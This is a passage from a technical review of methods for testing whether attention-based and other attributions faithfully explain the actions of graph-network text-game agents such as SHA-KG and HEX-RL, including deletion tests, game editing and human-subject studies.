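$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Here n is the number of triples and pₖ is the probability after k deletions. The area is 0.435 for attention, 0.325 for the best order and 0.475 for random orders. Attention does better than random orders but closes only about a quarter of the gap to the best order, mainly because it ranks "tree, in, forest" first.

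In a real agent, the effect of one deletion usually depends on what else is deleted. If several triples repeat the same information, as the location triples in SHA-KG's log do, the program should also delete them as a group.

SHA-KG and HEX-RL need further precautions. If the program deletes every triple that mentions the egg, the graph mask rules out "take egg" and its probability drops to zero, whatever the attention layers do. The probabilities should therefore come from before the mask. In SHA-KG, each fact is in both a sub-graph and the full graph. Deleting only the sub-graph copy tests the route through the sub-graph weights, while deleting only the full-graph copy tests the route through the query. The room description also still mentions the egg after the deletion. If the agent takes the egg anyway, the text may have supplied the same fact, and the triple wasn't necessary for the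 action.

### Facts that matter for one command

Deleting an entity can have a large effect without explaining the command. In this second invented example, a softmax turns the scores of three commands into probabilities.

| Graph | Scores for "take egg", "down", "look" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Without "you, in, forest" | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
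| Without "egg, is, interactable" | 1, 2, 1 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| Without "path, below, tree" | 3, 1, 2 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |

Deleting "you, in, forest" lowers the score for "take egg" by 2, just as deleting "egg, is, interactable" does. But deleting "you, in, forest" lowers the other commands' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. A measure based on the raw score would rate the two facts as equally important. Deleting "path, below, tree" changes the probabilities of the other two commands but not that of "take egg". A measure based on all the probabilities, such as the total variation distance, would give this fact an importance of 0.15, although it has nothing to do with taking the egg.

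In *Explain Your Move* (2020), Puri and colleagues wanted attributions for game-playing agents to be specific and relevant to the chosen action, so that evidence for one action doesn't get mixed up with evidence that bears on all of them.

Attention weights alone can't make this distinction. At each step, SHA-KG computes one set of weights and one state vector, and every command's probability depends on that vector. The attention map for "take egg" is therefore the same as the one for "down" and "look", whereas deletion ranks the facts separately for each command.

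### Graphs the agent never met in training

Deleting "egg, in, nest" from the graph may leave the egg with no location while the room description still puts it in the nest. If the agent never encountered such a mismatch in training, it may be responding to the unfamiliar input rather than to the missing fact. HEX-RL is partly protected against this because its training program randomly drops parts of the graph. Xu and colleagues don't describe anything similar for SHA-KG.

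In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) try to avoid the problem by keeping the edge and setting its attention score to zero before the softmax. The weights then still add up to 1, as they do in normal operation. In the first example of graph attention above, the scores were 1.0 for the egg itself, 1.5 for "nest" and 2.0 for "interactable".

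| Change | Weight on "interactable" | The egg's new number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 2.32 |
| Score set to zero | 0.12 | 1.79 |
| Edge deleted | 0 | 1.62 |

Setting the edge's score to zero removes most of its influence, but only because the original score was well above zero. If the score had been −1, raising it to zero would have given the edge more weight. The effect of this change therefore can't always be interpreted in the same way as the effect of deleting the edge.

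Editing the game is cleaner than deleting an entity, because the text and graph still agree. If a researcher changes *zork1* so that the egg is stuck to the nest, the game prints a new description and the agent extracts a new graph from it. The edit also tests the agent in a game where the egg is no longer interactable, whereas deletion only withholds the information that it is.

Editing the game takes more work, because someone has to change its program and check that it still works. New text may also contain words the agent has never read. Restoring a saved game in which the player has already taken the egg and left it elsewhere would take less work, since the game can already produce that scene. But the score, the stored graph and the game's history would also differ, and any of these could change the agent's action.

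### Editing Atari games

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used game editing to test explanations based on saliency maps. They first examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on such maps. All 46 equated the highlighted areas with what the agent focused on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental evidence. None of the nine claims based on maps from attention layers had been tested.

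Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form for such claims, which states which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour this leads to. Each part can then be used to make a prediction. For HEX-RL, a claim might be that "interactable" has the largest weight because the agent has learned to recognise things it can pick up, and therefore tries to take only those. The edited game with the stuck egg would test this, because the agent should leave the egg alone if the claim is right.

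Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. A *distortion* changes pixels but not the state of the game. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state but keeps the concept of interest, as when the whole scene is mirrored. A *fat-hand* intervention also changes the concept, as when the agent suddenly appears in another place. Most saliency methods use distortions, such as blurring part of the picture, which produce screens that the game could never show. For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues edited the state in ToyBox, a reprogrammed version of the games, so the game itself drew every picture. They trained actor-critic agents and compared three ways of making saliency maps.

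In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim for it, and the saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognises tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. But it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it. The highlight depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

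In *Amidar*, a game that resembles *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its position on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: by resetting it from time to time, setting it to random numbers, fixing it, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

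In *Amidar*, enemies seemed more salient when they were close, which would make sense if the agent had learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of normal play, the saliency of one of the five enemies correlated weakly with its distance (−0.28). When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy, the correlation was only −0.03. Moving the other enemies didn't show a clear effect either.

The tunnel and enemy tests measured how changing the game affects saliency, not how it affects the agent's actions. They refute an interpretation of the saliency maps, but they do not rule out that an agent aims at tunnels or avoids enemies. The score test is closer to the kind of test needed for SHA-KG and HEX-RL because it also measured behaviour. It supports the maps in one respect, since the score was salient and changing it made the agent play worse. But the maps did not show which changes would do the most harm.

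Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. Graph attention avoids part of this problem because its nodes have names, so nobody has to decide whether a patch of pixels is a tunnel. However, a node's name doesn't show how the network uses the node. The agent might use "interactable" to find things to pick up, or only to recognise a particular room.

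They also warn that repeated interventions wouldn't work well on agents with a recurrent network, because such agents can remember earlier inputs. For HEX-RL, a researcher should therefore restore the same memory before each test, though that memory may still contain information about the egg from before the intervention.

### Linking saliency to behaviour

Newer work found a closer connection between saliency and behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measure attention with saliency methods rather than the weights of an attention layer. Their main method starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each layer, working backwards until every pixel has a share. They add up the shares of the pixels in each object, such as the ball, and average the totals over 50 fixed game screens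 to get a profile of how much the agent relies on each object.

In *Breakout*, agents trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, had about 60% of this attention on the bricks by the end of training. Those trained with A2C and PPO, which are actor-critic methods, had about 20%. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

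A value of −1 means the agent earns nothing in the altered game. The value was close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and close to 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

In a version of *Pong* with two balls, only one ball affected the score, yet the agents still paid some attention to the other. Twenty agents then faced 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball that had more attention in their profile, but sometimes played the one that didn't affect the score. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences, so colour probably doesn't explain them.

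A third experiment suggests that the profile can detect shortcuts. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched the colour on a screen, and the agent relied more on its sense of its joints than on vision. It could have memorised where the buttons were. When Beylier and colleagues shifted the buttons by 10 cm at random during training, new agents relied significantly more on the sight of the buttons. They also performed much worse, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they relied on.

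These results are more encouraging than those of Atrey and colleagues, but they differ in linking an average over many screens to an agent's general weaknesses. An agent whose profile favours bricks will probably perform worse when the bricks change, but the profile doesn't explain why the agent moved the paddle left at a particular moment. Averaging SHA-KG's sub-graph weights over many saved positions might likewise predict which kind of missing fact would reduce its performance most, even if the weights at a single step explain little.

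### Randomising the network's parameters

The *parameter-randomisation check* tests whether an explanation depends on what an agent has learned. It replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers and computes the explanation again for the same input. If the two explanations look alike, they reflect the input more than the training. Beylier and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) for the concern that saliency maps are limited in how well they reflect what a model has learned. As a related precaution, Beylier and colleagues use the same 50 screens throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's parameters.

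Attention weights depend on the network's parameters, so randomising the parameters will normally change the individual weights. But the ranking of nodes may stay the same if the aggregation rule adds up the weights, since addition favours nodes with many neighbours. For example, an egg, a tree and a bottle might each have three neighbours, namely themselves, "interactable" and their own location. In an untrained network with nearly equal weights, "interactable" would get a total of about 1 from the three objects, while every other node would get about 0.33.

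"Interactable" would then rank first before the agent had played any games. Computing the same explanations with an untrained copy of HEX-RL would be an easy way to check this. If the untrained copy also produced "egg is interactable", the sentence would not be evidence that the agent had learned anything about eggs.

### Gradients and learned masks

Attention is one way to rank the edges of a graph, and several others use the trained network's output more directly. *Gradient attribution* measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. It is fast to compute, but it can miss facts that duplicate each other. Let x₁ be 1 if the graph contains "egg, is, interactable" and 0 if it doesn't, let x₂ do the same for "egg, in, nest", and suppose the network's score for "take egg" is

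$$y = 1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$$

The score is 1 if at least one of the two facts is present. When both are present, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 0, and the gradient for x₂ is also 0. Deleting either fact alone doesn't change the score, but deleting both lowers it to 0.

*Integrated gradients* solves this by adding up the gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

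Here x′ is the baseline. In the example, both variables rise together from 0 to 1, and the gradient with respect to each is 1 − α. Integrating this gives each fact an attribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the full score of 1. This division seems fair, though it requires the network to process graphs in which a fact is, say, 30% present.

A third approach searches for a small part of the graph that is enough for the network's answer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a sub-graph G_S, with the features X_S of its nodes, that shares as much information as possible with the prediction Y:

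$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S\big)$$

H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction. It is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find the sub-graph that leaves the least uncertainty. There are too many sub-graphs to try them all. The program therefore gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiplies the edge by it. To explain a particular answer y, it adjusts the mask M to minimise

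$$-\log P\big(Y=y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

where A is the table of edges and σ keeps each mask value between 0 and 1. The program also penalises large explanations, and at the end it removes the edges with low values.

The penalty affects which explanation is chosen. In the first deletion example, "take egg" has a probability of 0.15 without any triples, and each triple adds its effect to that. The table shows the sum of −log P and the penalty for the best sub-graph of each size.

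| Triples kept | Probability | Penalty 0.05 per triple | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.63 | **0.83** |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 | **0.59** | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.80 | **0.42** | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 1.22 |

The bold figure in each column is the lowest, and it gives an explanation of four, three or two triples, depending on the penalty. Anyone who reports such an explanation should also report the penalty.

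A sub-graph that is sufficient for the answer may still be unnecessary. Either of the two duplicate facts about the egg keeps the score at 1 on its own, so a small mask would keep one and drop the other. The agent would then seem to need only the fact that was kept, although it would have done just as well with the other.

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with gradients and with attention weights averaged over the layers of a GAT. The test graphs contained planted patterns, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, that determined the right answer. GNNExplainer identified the edges of these patterns 17.1% more accurately on average than the alternatives. They had to train a separate GAT to obtain the attention weights, so part of the difference may come from the networks rather than the explanation methods.

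They also object that an edge has the same attention weight for every node the network classifies, even if the edge matters for only some of them. An agent makes only one decision per step, so this objection doesn't apply in the same form, but using a single attention map for all commands creates an equivalent problem.

### Following attention through several layers

Averaging attention over layers ignores where the information goes. Shin and colleagues propose GATT, which follows every route from an edge to the node whose output needs explaining. On each route, it multiplies the edge's weight by all the later weights, and it then adds up the routes. For a network with L layers, target node v and an edge from i to j, the result is

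$$\phi^{v}_{i,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{j,i}$$

Here A(m) is the table of attention weights in layer m, and when m = L there are no later weights to multiply by.

In their example, an edge leads directly to the target node of a two-layer GAT. Its weight is 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information can cross the edge in the second layer, which contributes 0.25. It can also cross in the first layer and stay at the target node in the second, where the node's weight on itself is 0.25. This contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so the edge's total is 0.475.

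An average can mislead, as an invented edge one step further from the target shows. The edge has a weight of 0.9 in both layers, but its information can reach the target only by crossing it in the first layer and the direct edge in the second, so GATT gives it 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The average ranks the distant edge first, by 0.9 to 0.575, while GATT ranks it second.

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues set edge scores to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's confidence fell. They then calculated how well the attributions correlated with these falls, using 100 target nodes in each of seven data sets. For a two-layer GAT on Cora, a data set of scientific papers, the correlation was 0.85 with GATT, 0.18 with averaged attention and about 0 with random attributions. So the same attention weights can explain the network's behaviour well or badly, depending on how the researcher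 combines them.

The correlations were much weaker for GATv2, the more flexible version of GAT. On Cora, the correlation was only 0.10 with GATT and 0.01 with averaged attention. Across all data sets and both network depths, GATT's correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for GAT but from 0.03 to 0.27 for GATv2. The test itself may be one reason, because setting a score to zero may strengthen some edges and weaken others. GATT did better at predicting whether the answer would change at all, but the low correlations are a reason not to assume that a more flexible attention layer gives more faithful weights.

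GATT could rank the edges inside SHA-KG's GATs if they have several layers, but it wouldn't explain why the agent chose a command. It covers only the GATs and omits the upper attention levels and the networks that choose the command's words. Like other attention-based explanations, it also doesn't account for the size of the values that the attention weights multiply.

### Scores against known answers

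In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) present a benchmark for which a computer can work out the correct explanations. Most of the tasks are to predict whether a molecule contains certain groups of atoms, such as a benzene ring, so the correct explanation is the atoms in those groups. They trained 195 configurations for each combination of network, task and method, and examined the best 10%, all of which had over 95% predictive performance.

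"Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks" found that attention "performed poorly" as an explanation. The attributions came from averaging the attention weights over the layers and splitting each edge's weight equally between its two nodes. The most accurate methods were integrated gradients and CAM, which applies the network's final output weights to each node separately. Most methods also did worse on GATs than on other networks, so having attention doesn't necessarily make a GAT easier to explain. The paper adds that a better way of turning attention into attributions might improve the results, and GATT is an attempt at this.

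They also deliberately corrupted the training data. In one experiment, a network had to detect one group of atoms, but a second group appeared with it more and more often. The network increasingly learned to look for both, so a faithful explanation should highlight the second group too, even though it is irrelevant to the task. CAM and integrated gradients did this most consistently. As a control, they tried untrained networks, whose explanations were no better than random on average.

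Shin and colleagues used two artificial tasks where the correct explanation is known. It is the edges of a planted house pattern in BA-Shapes, and the path from an infected node to the target in Infection. Each score below is the probability that a correct edge ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives about 0.5. "Gradient" means plain gradient saliency.

| Network and task | Averaged attention | GATT | Gradient | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer |
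|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 0.798 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.623 | 0.892 |
| GAT, Infection | 0.879 | 0.998 | 0.824 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 0.788 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.523 | 0.932 |
| GATv2, Infection | 0.472 | 0.863 | 0.771 | 0.785 | 0.761 |

GNNExplainer beats averaged attention in every row, which agrees with Ying and colleagues, and GATT beats GNNExplainer in every row. Integrated gradients, which did very well on molecules, is close to guessing on BA-Shapes, probably because BA-Shapes nodes have no informative features and the graph's structure alone determines the answer. Another method, FastDnX, had the best score on BA-Shapes with GATv2 (0.992) but was no better than guessing on Infection (0.506).

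*On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) concludes more generally that attribution methods usually behave differently across data sets, networks and levels of sparsity (how much of the graph the explanation keeps), so a ranking of methods from one benchmark isn't reliable for another. None of the tasks described here involves an agent that reads text and types commands, so the table can't show which method would be best for SHA-KG.

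The known answers also show only which edges determine the right solution, and a network might solve the task another way. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for one of their tasks but consider it unlikely because the networks were very accurate. It is a more serious worry for text games, where an agent can earn points by repeating a memorised route.

### Signed attributions and recent tests

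Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a fact that counts for an action from one that counts against it. If "troll, in, room" has a large weight when the agent types "go north", the agent could be leaving because of the troll or in spite of it. Deletion and gradients can distinguish these cases, because deleting the fact would lower the probability of "go north" in the first case and raise it in the second.

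*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) extends this with APEX, a framework for designing the network and the explanation together. Aumann-Shapley attribution divides the output among the inputs by integrating along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients does. In the example with two facts about the egg, the integral had an exact answer because the score was a polynomial. For an ordinary neural network, a program has to approximate the integral.

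APEX gives each node a positive value if it supports the predicted class and a negative value if it counts against that class. When the network classifies a sentence as negative, for instance, words such as "painful" and "mess" get positive values. These examples are plausible but weak evidence for APEX, because people would pick the same words without knowing anything about the network. A better argument for APEX is that it computes the values exactly, though this guarantees only that they are correct relative to the chosen baseline.

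Most existing graph networks don't have such a guarantee. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) ranked edges by their gradients, removed the top 10%, and compared the effect with that of removing random edges. On a scale where 0 means no better than random, the best method, GFT, averaged 31.30 across data sets, followed by GraphSAGE with 27.23 and GIT with 24.26. The others scored 14 or below. Only a few methods beat random removal consistently, so being able to compute an explanation for a network isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

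### Comparing the rankings on a text-game agent

GNNExplainer works with any graph network that passes messages between neighbours, including GATs, so a researcher could adapt it to SHA-KG. It would explain a command instead of a predicted class by searching for a small set of triples that keeps the command's probability high. The text and the agent's memory would stay fixed, and each triple would have one mask value for its copies in the sub-graph and the full graph. With separate values, GNNExplainer could hide a triple in one graph while the agent still used it in the other. Ying and colleagues allow a separate mask for each type of relation, which suits a knowledge graph, but SHA-KG's GATs ignore the names of relations, so they could not distinguish two triples in the same sub-graph that join the same nodes.

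The next step is to rank each saved position's triples by attention, GATT, integrated gradients and the learned mask, then compute a deletion curve for each ranking. Random orders and an untrained copy of the agent would serve as controls. This comparison slightly favours the learned mask, because GNNExplainer chooses its triples by hiding others and measuring how the probability changes, and the deletion curve measures nearly the same thing. Attention weights don't have this advantage because they come from the agent's ordinary computation.

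Game editing gives a fairer test because none of the methods trains on edited games. Editing the game for every position is impractical, so it makes sense to do it only where the rankings disagree. If attention ranks "egg, is, interactable" first and the learned mask ranks "egg, in, nest" first, the researcher can make one version in which the egg is stuck and another in which it lies on a branch. An agent that relies mainly on the first fact should leave the stuck egg alone but still take the one on the branch.

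## Testing the explanations on people

Editing a game can show whether an agent relies on the fact named in its explanation, but not whether the explanation helps anyone understand the agent. Peng and colleagues tested HEX-RL's explanations on people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. In each study, participants gave their opinions by choosing between two explanations or rating how far they agreed with a statement.

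### Choosing between two explanations

The main study had 40 participants, who were generally unfamiliar with the games. Each first read a description of a game, answered questions about it and played a short demonstration. They then judged single steps after seeing the scene, the agent's command and two explanations. One was a quotation from the game, based on text attention, and the other was HEX-RL's usual set of templated facts.

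Peng and colleagues prepared 60 of these pairs from *zork1*, *library* and *balances*, and gave each participant 10 at random. For each pair, participants said which explanation made them more confident that the agent had made the right choice, which expressed more human-like thinking, and which made them understand the choice. This produced 400 judgements per question, with an average of between six and seven for each pair and a minimum of five.

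Participants preferred the graph explanations on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The margin was slightly smaller for human-likeness. Those who preferred the quoted text found it intuitive but often incoherent, and they found the graph explanations more robotic.

Agreement between participants was only "fair", which means a kappa above 0.2. Kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce:

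$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two people each choose the graph explanation 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of pairs by chance. With a kappa of 0.2, they would agree on about 66% of pairs and still disagree on about a third.

The result for each pair is the majority's choice, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. If every participant had a 60% chance of choosing the graph explanation, a majority of five would choose it for 68% of the pairs.

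### Form, relevance and attention

The two explanations differ in more than the attention that selected them. One is a passage from a description participants had just read, and the other is a short statement in the first person or about a single object. For "use key" in *library*, the room description doesn't mention a key, so "I have key" also gave participants useful new information. They might have preferred almost any fact about the key, however the program selected it.

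The published examples support this suspicion. Peng and colleagues chose steps whose graph explanations had received high or low ratings. All four highly rated explanations repeat a word from the command ("egg", "bottle", "key" and, for "go north", "north"), while none of the three poorly rated ones does. Seven examples are too few to prove this, but a program that looked for facts containing a word from the command could have produced much the same successful explanations without attention weights.

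The study therefore needed more comparisons, all with the same templates and the same number of facts:

| Alternative to HEX-RL's explanation | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Facts chosen at random from the current sub-graphs | Whether attention selects better facts than chance does |
| Facts that share a word with the command | Whether attention adds anything to simple word matching |
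| Facts selected by an untrained copy of the network | Whether the agent's training improves the selection |

If people liked random facts as much as HEX-RL's, their preference would be for the form of the explanation. If they liked matching facts just as much, they would be preferring relevance to the command. Even if people preferred HEX-RL's facts in every comparison, this would show only that those facts are more plausible, because participants couldn't see what determined the command.

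### Three questions, perhaps one impression

The answers to the three questions were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.70 between confidence and understanding, 0.67 between confidence and human-likeness, and 0.89 between human-likeness and understanding, where 1 means that the answers to two questions put the explanations in the same order. Participants may have formed one general impression of each explanation and used it to answer all three questions, although a good explanation could also do well on each question for separate reasons. Either way, the three significant results are much weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

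The question about confidence is also a problem when the agent's choice is wrong. An explanation would count as better if it made people more confident in HEX-RL's apparently pointless move west in *library*, but a useful explanation should make them doubt the move. The study could have separated good moves from bad ones and checked whether explanations raised confidence in the good moves and lowered it in the bad ones.

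### Whole games and the three filters

In another study, participants read a game's log and goal and wrote a short summary. They then rated five statements about either the step-by-step explanations or the whole-game explanation from 1 to 5. At least five people rated each explanation. The statements covered confidence, human-likeness, ease of understanding, ease of reading, and whether participants understood the sequence of actions given the goal. Only ratings of the last statement differed significantly, in favour of the whole-game explanations. The other ratings were similar, though a study of this kind can easily miss a small difference.

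Most participants said the condensed version made the agent's goals easier to understand. It may have helped because it was short, regardless of which steps the filters kept. In three of the four published explanations, the commands are the last ones in the log: the last two for taking the egg, the last three for taking the book, and the last one for opening the window. A log cut to its last few commands would therefore be a good control.

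The statement about confidence was also different here, with participants rating how confident they were that they could match the agent's score by following the explanation. Peng and colleagues could have tested this directly by letting participants play. In *library*, for example, a player would soon get stuck because the command to unlock the door is missing.

To test the filters that select the steps, they recruited 30 participants and added one filter at a time:

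- **Adding CALM to the counting filter.** Participants significantly preferred the result for confidence and understanding, but not for human-likeness. This is a little surprising for a language model that learned from human play.
- **Adding the filter for shared objects, places and rewards.** Participants significantly preferred the result on all three questions.

The correlations between questions were even higher in these tests, from 0.79 to 0.90. Peng and colleagues conclude that all three filters are necessary, but they compared only three of the possible combinations. They didn't test the counting filter and the last filter together without CALM, so CALM might be unnecessary when the last filter is used. Each filter also removes steps, and participants may have preferred shorter explanations. Removing the same number of steps at random would test that.

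### Predicting what the agent will do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out that ratings of confidence and understanding measure people's opinions of an explanation. They recommend adding tasks with right and wrong answers, such as predicting the agent's next action or identifying its goal. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because some actions are easy to guess. For example, almost anyone would predict "take egg" for an agent beside a jewelled egg.

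In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict what an agent would do in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four objects. After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. One group also saw saliency maps of which features of the objects mattered, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

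After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked. Those who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but saliency maps had only a marginal one (p = 0.086). Attention weights are more like saliency maps than reward bars, since they point to parts of the input without giving the expected benefit of an action.

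The predictions were much less favourable to explanations. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.
- At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants tried to use all the information they had seen, while the control group could rely on a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy".
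- At two decisions where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than random guessing.

So an explanation can improve people's general account of an agent but worsen their predictions in some situations, which an average over all decisions would hide. For HEX-RL, the researchers should report results for movement commands separately from those for commands about objects, because the graph explanations seem to suit one much better than the other.

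In Anderson and colleagues' study, participants predicted each choice before they saw its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. A test of HEX-RL should use the same order, because seeing "egg is interactable" before predicting the command would give participants most of the answer. They should study explanations from earlier steps and then predict a new command from a short list, without seeing the explanation for that step.

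### When people prefer the less useful explanation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared opinions with performance directly. Participants judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it either by showing four meals it classed as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

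Among the 65 people who saw explanations during this task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredients. If the same were true of text games, people could prefer HEX-RL's graph explanations and still notice fewer of its bad moves than they would with another kind of explanation.

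The study also gives a reason not to rely on prediction alone. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind, so the task didn't reveal the difference in catching mistakes. Their preferences were also reversed, with 62% favouring the AI that showed similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision but can ignore it when making their own.

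Prediction is still a reasonable test of whether someone has learned how an agent behaves. But if the explanations are meant to help people supervise HEX-RL, participants should supervise it in the test, for example by deciding whether to let each command go ahead.

### Finding a fault

A fault-finding task is closer to that purpose. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the agent had an unplanned fault. Its estimates included large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it attacked enemies, because it had learned them while still making random moves that sometimes hit friendly units. Only 8 of the 124 participants mentioned this. All 8 had seen the reward bars, so the bars helped, but most people who saw them still missed the fault.

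*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) made diagnosing an agent's failures the participants' main task. One of the researchers, Mark Riedl, also worked on HEX-RL. The team trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients in a small simulated world, then changed the world so that the agents failed. The 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. To identify the cause, they chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

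A group of 37 people also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the correct action. The other 33 did not.

| Change to the world | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
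| All four | 65% | 27% |

The differences are large, and the group with explanations didn't take significantly longer. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than any of HEX-RL's ratings, but it concerns counterfactual images, not attention. Like HEX-RL's study, this one also lacks a control. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent to a world that never changed during training, so an ordinary picture of that world might have revealed the missing or moved object just as well.

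Participants who saw the images also reported more trust in the agent (p ≈ 0.034), although it had failed in every scenario. They may have been thinking of the explanations when they answered, but the result is another reason not to treat higher trust as a benefit in itself.

HEX-RL would suit a similar study. Gyevnar and Towers' goal-identification task requires agents trained for different rewards, and HEX-RL already has two versions, one trained with the exploration reward and one without. Participants could read a log with its explanations and say which version had played.

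The researchers could create a fault by letting a fixed script choose the commands while HEX-RL's network reads the same game and computes its attention as usual. The script would type "take egg" whatever the graph contained, and the explanation might still be "egg is interactable". These explanations would be unfaithful because the network didn't choose the commands. Participants would compare logs from the script with logs from the real agent, matched for score and length, and try to identify the script. Some would see the facts selected by attention, some random or matching facts, and some no explanation. If the attention group did no better than the others, the explanations wouldn't be helping people tell when the network was in control. Participants could also rate the explanations, which would show whether they like the unfaithful ones just as much.
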